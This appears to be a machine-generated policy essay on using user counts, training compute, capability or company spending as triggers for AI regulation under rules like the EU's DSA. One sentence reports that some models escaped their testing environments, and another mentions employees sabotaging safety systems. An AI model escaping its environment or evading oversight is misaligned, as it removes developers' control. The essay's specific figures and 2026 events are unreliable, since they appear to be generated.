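The regulator should look more closely at a company that changes its definition of a user just before it would cross the threshold. Suppose a company reports 41 million users for its chatbot, then 44 million, and then 42 million after it stops counting people who sent only one prompt. The regulator should ask for the latest figure under both definitions. If the old definition gives 47 million, the audience hasn't shrunk. The company may still have a good reason for the change, such as a new court ruling, but it should have to state that reason.

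Splitting off a feature can have the same effect. If a company moves its chatbot's search into a separate app, it might report 30 million users for each. The regulator should ask how many different people use at least one of the two apps, and whether the apps share accounts and an underlying system.

Because a chatbot's search count depends on how readily it searches the web, auditors should also record what share of prompts trigger a search. If that share drops sharply as the count approaches 45 million, the company should explain why.

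If a site has 2 million users, it is harmless for the company to report only that the count is "below 45 million". The same statement is more worrying if a national panel suggests that the service reaches 8% or 9% of the population, and the regulator should then demand the number and the method. The company should also explain a reported count that stays flat while panels in several countries show growth. The panels may be wrong about the exact size of the audience, but they are less likely to all be wrong about whether it is growing.

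### Privacy, trade secrets and small companies

Saving data for an audit conflicts with the principle that companies should keep personal data no longer than necessary. A full record of who used a chatbot and when would be sensitive even without the prompts, and a leak could expose millions of people.

A sample would avoid most of this risk. The company could save the usage records of a random 1% of accounts and delete the rest on its normal schedule. For a service with 45 million active accounts, that is 450,000 accounts, and scaling up the sample would give the total to within about 0.3%, or 130,000 accounts, far less than Roblox's margin of 1.6 million. The company would have to keep all of each sampled account's activity for the month, or the auditor couldn't tell which accounts were active.

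Trade secrets are easier to protect. A company can publish who counts as a user and how large the error may be without revealing how it detects bots, since only the auditor needs the detection rules.

The cost of an audit is a more serious problem for small companies. Article 19 of the DSA already exempts platforms run by micro and small enterprises from publishing a count, although a regulator can still ask for one. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. An AI start-up that small can still reach many people, so staff numbers are a poor guide to whether its count needs checking. The reported user count, checked roughly against a panel, is a better guide.

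### Who should check figures below the threshold

Yearly audits begin only after designation, so a company that reports 43 or 44 million users needs a separate check. If these companies chose and paid their own auditors, they would be hiring the people whose findings could put them in the top tier. It would be better for the national coordinator to choose the auditor and send the company the bill.

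The coordinator could order a full check of any service that reports more than 36 million users, which is 80% of the threshold. A company reporting less than that would have to undercount its audience by more than 20% to be wrongly left out, and an error that large has a fair chance of showing up in panels. For smaller services, the coordinator could check the written definition and audit a few at random.

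OpenAI reported 41.3 million users of ChatGPT's search for the six months to March 2025, so this rule would have triggered a check half a year before the company's published figure passed the threshold. The auditor would have had to ask which parts of ChatGPT to count, and the Commission could have started earlier on that question, which later delayed the designation.

The rule would put most of the work on a few countries, especially Ireland, so the coordinators would probably need a shared team of data specialists. It must also be clear which regulator is responsible for each company. PPC Land noticed that when the Commission designated Reddit, the Commission's press release named the Irish regulator as the national supervisor, but its list named the Dutch one.

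### What deployers would have to report

If a law counted everyone a model reaches, the model provider couldn't produce the figure alone. Each deployer would have to send the provider at least one number a month, the number of people in the EU who used its product and received output from the model. It would also need to state which model it used, whether it counted people, accounts or devices, and how large the error might be. It wouldn't have to send names, email addresses or conversations.

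Deployers may not want to give their supplier even that number. A start-up that sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's model also competes with ChatGPT, and its monthly user figures would be valuable to OpenAI. The start-up could instead send its figures to the regulator, which would give OpenAI only a total across deployers. Where a deployer buys the model through a cloud company or another intermediary, each contract in the chain would have to include the reporting duty.

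These reports would be less reliable than the provider's own count. A small deployer may know how many conversations its helpdesk had but not how many different customers used it. The regulator could exempt deployers with fewer than 10,000 monthly users and still know the maximum number of people left out. If a provider had 2,000 exempt deployers, the count would miss fewer than 20 million people, and probably far fewer. The regulator could estimate the actual number by questioning a random 100 of those deployers.

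Adding up deployers' reports would still count some people more than once. In France, 51% of people who use generative AI use more than one service, according to Arcep (2026). The survey doesn't show how many of those services run on the same model, and many users wouldn't know which model they are using. The regulator could find out by asking people which products they use and matching the answers to the models that deployers name in their reports.

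## Whether a user count is the right trigger for AI duties

Even an accurate user count is a good trigger only if services with more users tend to do more harm. For some of AI's harms, they clearly do. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each month. It would put 450 people at risk if it had 45 million users, and four or five if it had 450,000. A yearly audit costing €1 million would cost the larger service about two cents per user and the smaller one €2.22.

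Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Regulating Internet Services by Size*, accept that harm may grow with a company's size. They also accept that big companies can usually afford compliance more easily, so exempting newcomers can help competition. But they oppose adding size thresholds to Section 230, the US law that mostly shields websites from liability for what their users post. Miers was working for Google when the essay came out.

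A user count is also harder to dispute than a judgment of each service's dangers. When the Commission drafted the DSA, it considered "qualitative" criteria, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy. It rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, costlier and less predictable, according to the *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) in Amazon's challenge to its designation (case T-367/23). ChatGPT's ten-month wait supports the Commission's reasoning, since the non-numerical part of the test caused the delay.

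But total harm also depends on the risk to each user. A companion app with 5 million users that gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them each month puts 500 people a month at risk. That is more people than the chatbot with 45 million users puts at risk, though the app is far below the threshold.

### What the General Court decided about size and risk

Zalando made a similar objection in court, arguing that a user count is the wrong way to identify dangerous platforms, according to A&L Goodbody. Garot reports that it wanted a qualitative criterion instead. After losing, the company maintained that its curated shop poses no systemic risks, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

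The General Court answered that the user threshold was not "manifestly inappropriate", because people can use marketplaces to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population. In Garot's reading, the Court seemed to accept that some kinds of platform are riskier than others, but this did not make a common threshold unlawful.

Amazon's case, decided in November 2025, tested the same rule more thoroughly. Amazon had reported more than 45 million users and did not dispute the count. It argued that the threshold itself violated the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

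The EU General Court agreed that the rule interferes with that freedom. The extra duties can cost a company a great deal, force it to reorganise its work and require difficult technical solutions. The EU can limit the freedom for a good enough reason, however, and the Court rejected each of Amazon's arguments that it had none:

- Amazon argued that marketplaces can't pose "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they don't form a system in which one failure spreads to the others. The Court replied that the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole, which a single marketplace can cause.
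- Amazon argued that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The Court replied that a good record so far doesn't rule out future failures, and that a larger audience means more people can buy a dangerous product.
- Amazon proposed milder rules, such as leaving marketplaces out or treating the user count as a presumption that a company could rebut. The Court held that the existence of a milder option isn't enough to make a law invalid, and that these options would work less well anyway.
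- Amazon complained about the cost, including complex changes to its computer systems, but gave no estimate for those changes. The Court held that consumer protection can justify even significant losses for some companies.

The second answer matters most for AI. The Court considered it enough that a failure at a large marketplace could reach more people than one at a small marketplace. It did not find that large marketplaces are more dangerous per visitor. The same reasoning would probably protect a user threshold for chatbots in a law about misleading answers or harm to users' mental health.

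A court ruling that upheld a user threshold would not show that the threshold is the best choice. The legislature has wide discretion in this area, so judges strike down only rules that are manifestly inappropriate. A legislator choosing a trigger for AI duties should apply a stricter test.

Amazon also pointed out that a platform can reach much of one country and stay far below 45 million users. The Court considered such a platform less likely to cause risks at EU level. That is a fair reading of the DSA, but a chatbot used by half of Sweden would have only about 5 million users, and slanted answers about a Swedish election could still do serious damage there. An additional threshold of, say, a quarter of any member state's population would cover such a chatbot.

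### Unclear measures, sudden duties and reasons to stay small

Goldman and Miers's practical criticisms apply to almost any law with a size threshold. Companies define "monthly active users" differently, and usually nobody audits their counts. Some legislators don't define their units. A Florida bill set its threshold at 100 million "monthly individual platform participants", a term Goldman and Miers call incoherent. The DSA at least defines its unit, the active recipient.

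A large audience also doesn't mean that an organization can afford heavy duties. Goldman and Miers give the example of the Wikimedia Foundation, which in 2021 ran Wikipedia, one of the world's most popular websites, with about 250 employees and 120 contractors. They would therefore apply extra duties only to services that pass both a usage test and a revenue test.

A revenue test makes sense if the main worry is the cost of compliance, but not if it is how many people a failure could affect, because a free chatbot with 50 million users and almost no income would be exempt. Reducing the fee or paying for the audit would help a popular service with little money without leaving its users unprotected.

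The sudden jump in duties is a more serious problem. Suppose the extra duties cost a company €5 million a year and it earns 50 cents of profit per user. Growing from 44.9 million users to 45 million would bring in €50,000 and cost €5 million. The company would need about 55 million users to make as much as it did just below the threshold. This gives a company that expects to level off at 48 million users a good reason to stop at 44 million, though it would matter little to one that expects to double in a year.

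Goldman and Miers expect companies to respond with "countermoves". A company might split its service into smaller ones, collect more data about where its users are, or sell itself to a larger competitor that already has the necessary compliance staff. Regulators can forbid artificial splitting, as the Digital Markets Act does, but a sale is harder to object to on those grounds. A chatbot start-up with 40 million EU users could be worth more to Google than to its founders, partly because Google already pays for audits. If Google bought it, the market would have one fewer competitor.

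Their broader principle is that a rule worth having should apply to companies of every size. California took this approach when it extended to small companies its duty to mark AI-generated images. The approach works for duties that cost little, but yearly audits can be worth the money at one company and ruinous at another.

### Dangers that need few users or none

All of these objections assume that the harm comes from ordinary use, but some of the worst dangers of AI do not. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, the damage depends on whether one capable criminal gets access to the model, not on whether it has 45 million users.

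Anthropic's model Mythos is the clearest recent case of a potentially dangerous model with few users. When the company announced it in early April 2026, it described the model as too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. A law based on user numbers would have ranked Mythos below many ordinary apps. The US government instead issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release to trusted partners.

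Other dangers arise before a model has any outside users. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites evidence that models can become dangerously capable while only their developer is using them. The Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, mentions recent incidents in which models at this stage escaped their testing environments.

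Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add risks that have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government could steal the methods a developer uses to train its models, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, which the model could disrupt even though its user count is zero.

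Changing the user threshold can't make it cover these cases. Lowering it from 45 million to 45,000 would subject thousands of harmless services to the rules and still miss a model that only 3,000 of its developer's staff use.

### Compute, capability and company size

Training compute is the most common alternative to a user count, and the AI Act uses it for its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination, because more compute tends to produce more capable models.

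The main advantage of a compute threshold over a user count is that it can apply earlier. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and ARI would cover developers as soon as they begin a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can also monitor training from outside to some extent, because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out.

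Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute will remain a good guide to capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Such models also improve when they run longer on an answer, and a training threshold does not count that computation. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

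They also show that compute is harder to count than it sounds. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the final model, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for a part of the training that failed and had to be repeated, and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 10.5 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁶. If the law excludes either the failed part or the artificial data, the model falls below the threshold. Zalando's dispute over which visitors to count was of the same kind.

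Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to find out whether it could help with a cyberattack, however few people use it, but capability is also the hardest trigger to apply. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or the risk of losing control of a model. A law could name "severe cyber capability" as its trigger today, but two competent testers might disagree about whether a model has it.

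Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, if finding one brings heavy duties. Secret tests are one possible response. In July 2026 the White House was negotiating classified benchmarks to decide which models a voluntary review would cover, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026), a blog citing the Financial Times. Developers can't easily train a model to fail a test they haven't seen, but they also can't tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

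Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would cover everything the company does, including its security and its unreleased models. The regulator wouldn't need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, which is a recurring problem for triggers based on models.

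Spending is easier to check than capability because companies already keep accounts, although "AI research" is not a standard accounting category. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers has some freedom in how it divides the cost, and it might also spread its research across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be easy to spot.

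They take more seriously the objection that a spending threshold will miss small companies if dangerous abilities spread to the cheaper models those companies make. The threshold also misses small companies with large audiences. A firm of 40 people could build a companion app on somebody else's model and attract 60 million users while spending almost nothing on research.

| Trigger | Risks it catches best | Risks it tends to miss | How easy it is to measure |
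|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that grow with ordinary use, such as slanted answers or emotional dependence | Help with cyberattacks, and anything that happens before release | Fairly easy for a company's own app, hard when a model reaches people through other companies |
| Training compute | Dangers from very capable models, including unreleased ones | Strong small models, and popular apps built on weak ones | Fairly easy, apart from disputes over what to include |
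| Measured capability | Help with attacks or weapons, whatever the audience | Harm from wide use of ordinary models, and abilities nobody tested | Hard, since experts have not agreed on the tests |
| Company spending | Poor security and risky internal use at large developers | Small companies with dangerous models or large audiences | Fairly easy from accounts, apart from defining AI research |

Several recent proposals combine these measures. ARI's proposal requires both 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year. Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of more than 10²⁵ operations plus either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Both expect that the law may eventually need a capability test.

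The three proposals are worded similarly, but their details can lead them to cover different companies. Take a laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $300 million, spends $600 million a year on research and earns $50 million. ARI's rule would cover it, but Anthropic's and Ball and Ramakrishnan's would not. None of the three uses the number of users, which fits their focus on catastrophic risks but leaves out most of the harms that the DSA addresses.

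### How far a six-month average lags behind

Where a user count is the right trigger, the law still has to apply it in time. A six-month average always lags behind a growing service, and the faster the growth, the larger the gap. If N people used the service in the latest month and the number grows by a factor of g each month, the average is:

AMAR = N × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + 1/g⁴ + 1/g⁵) ÷ 6

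OpenAI's reported average for ChatGPT search rose from 41.3 million to 120.4 million users between two reports six months apart, a factor of 2.92. If growth was steady, that is 19.5% a month. At that rate, the six-month average is about 67% of the latest month's figure, so a service that reports an average of 45 million users already had about 67 million in the latest month.

The six monthly totals behind that report would be roughly 27.5, 32.9, 39.3, 47.0, 56.2 and 67.1 million. The service passed 45 million in the fourth month, about two months before its six-month average did.

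The reporting schedule can cause a longer delay than the averaging. A company whose average is just under 45 million when it publishes need not publish again for six months. At the same growth rate, it would next report an average of 131 million, and 196 million people would have used the service in the latest month. Few services could keep growing that fast, but one that did would double its audience again in the four months between designation and the start of the duties.

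If growth was steady, ChatGPT search had about 62 million EU users in March 2025, when its published average was still below the threshold. Actual growth was probably less steady.

The gap shrinks as a service matures. OpenAI's published average grew by only 17% between its two most recent reports, or about 2.6% a month. At that rate, the average is 94% of the latest month's figure, so a service reporting an average of 45 million has about 48 million users. The delay is therefore mainly a problem with new products, which are also the ones regulators know least about.

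### Reducing the delay and the jump

A shorter averaging period is the simplest remedy. The table shows how many people would be using a service when its average reached 45 million.

| Averaging period | Users in the latest month, at 19.5% monthly growth | At 2.6% monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45 million | 45 million |
| 3 months | 53 million | 46 million |
| 6 months | 67 million | 48 million |
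| 12 months | 100 million | 52 million |

Goldman and Miers recommend averaging user counts over at least 12 months to smooth out the effects of holidays and brief fashions. That would be a poor choice for AI, since a fast-growing chatbot could reach 100 million people before its average crossed the threshold. But with a very short period, one unusual month could trigger the heavier duties. If a service has 60 million users in one month and 40 million in the others, its three-month average reaches 47 million, which is above the threshold, while its six-month average stays below it.

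A duty to notify avoids this trade-off. A company would have to tell the regulator within, say, two weeks of any month in which it had more than 45 million users, but the regulator would still use the six-month average to decide whether to designate it. The Digital Markets Act already requires companies to notify the Commission within two months of meeting its thresholds.

This would be very little extra work for companies, because they already have to count their users every month. On the steady-growth estimate, OpenAI would have sent its notice in March 2025, seven months before it published a figure above the threshold. The Commission could have used those months to work out whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

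Provisional designation would go further by starting some duties as soon as the monthly count crossed the threshold. They would lapse if the average didn't confirm the crossing within six months. A regulator could reasonably ask for a written risk assessment and a named contact person at that stage. A full audit or a redesign of the product would be harder to justify, because the General Court treats the heavier duties as an interference with the freedom to conduct a business. A strict time limit would help, like the one in ARI's proposal, under which emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

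None of this removes the jump in duties at 45 million users, but graded duties would spread it over several thresholds. In the earlier example, the company faced €5 million in new costs all at once. A law could instead require a risk assessment costing €1 million at 15 million users, an outside check of the user count and safety tests costing another €1.5 million at 30 million, and the remaining €2.5 million of duties at 45 million. The company would then need 5 million extra users to make up for crossing the last threshold, instead of 10 million.

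The drawback is that services could dispute three thresholds instead of one. A service with 29.8 million users would have the same reason to question its count as one with 44.8 million, although less money would be at stake. Graded duties would suit the other triggers too. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the top tier, because the proposal doesn't specify where that tier begins or who pays.

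When a law combines triggers, its coverage depends heavily on whether a service must meet all of them or only one. Goldman and Miers want a service to meet every test before any duty applies, which reduces the number of companies covered by mistake. For AI, that approach would often exempt companies that should be covered. A law that required both 45 million users and 10²⁵ operations would not have covered Mythos in April 2026, because hardly anyone could use it, and it would also exclude a very popular companion app built on a small model.

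Joining the triggers with "or" would cover both companies but give them the same duties. The companion app's maker has no frontier research to protect from spies, and Anthropic had no mass audience for Mythos whose well-being it could assess. It makes more sense to match the duties to each trigger. Companies with a large audience would have to study and reduce the effects of everyday use, while those with high compute or research spending would have duties on security, testing and internal use. A company like OpenAI would have both sets of duties.
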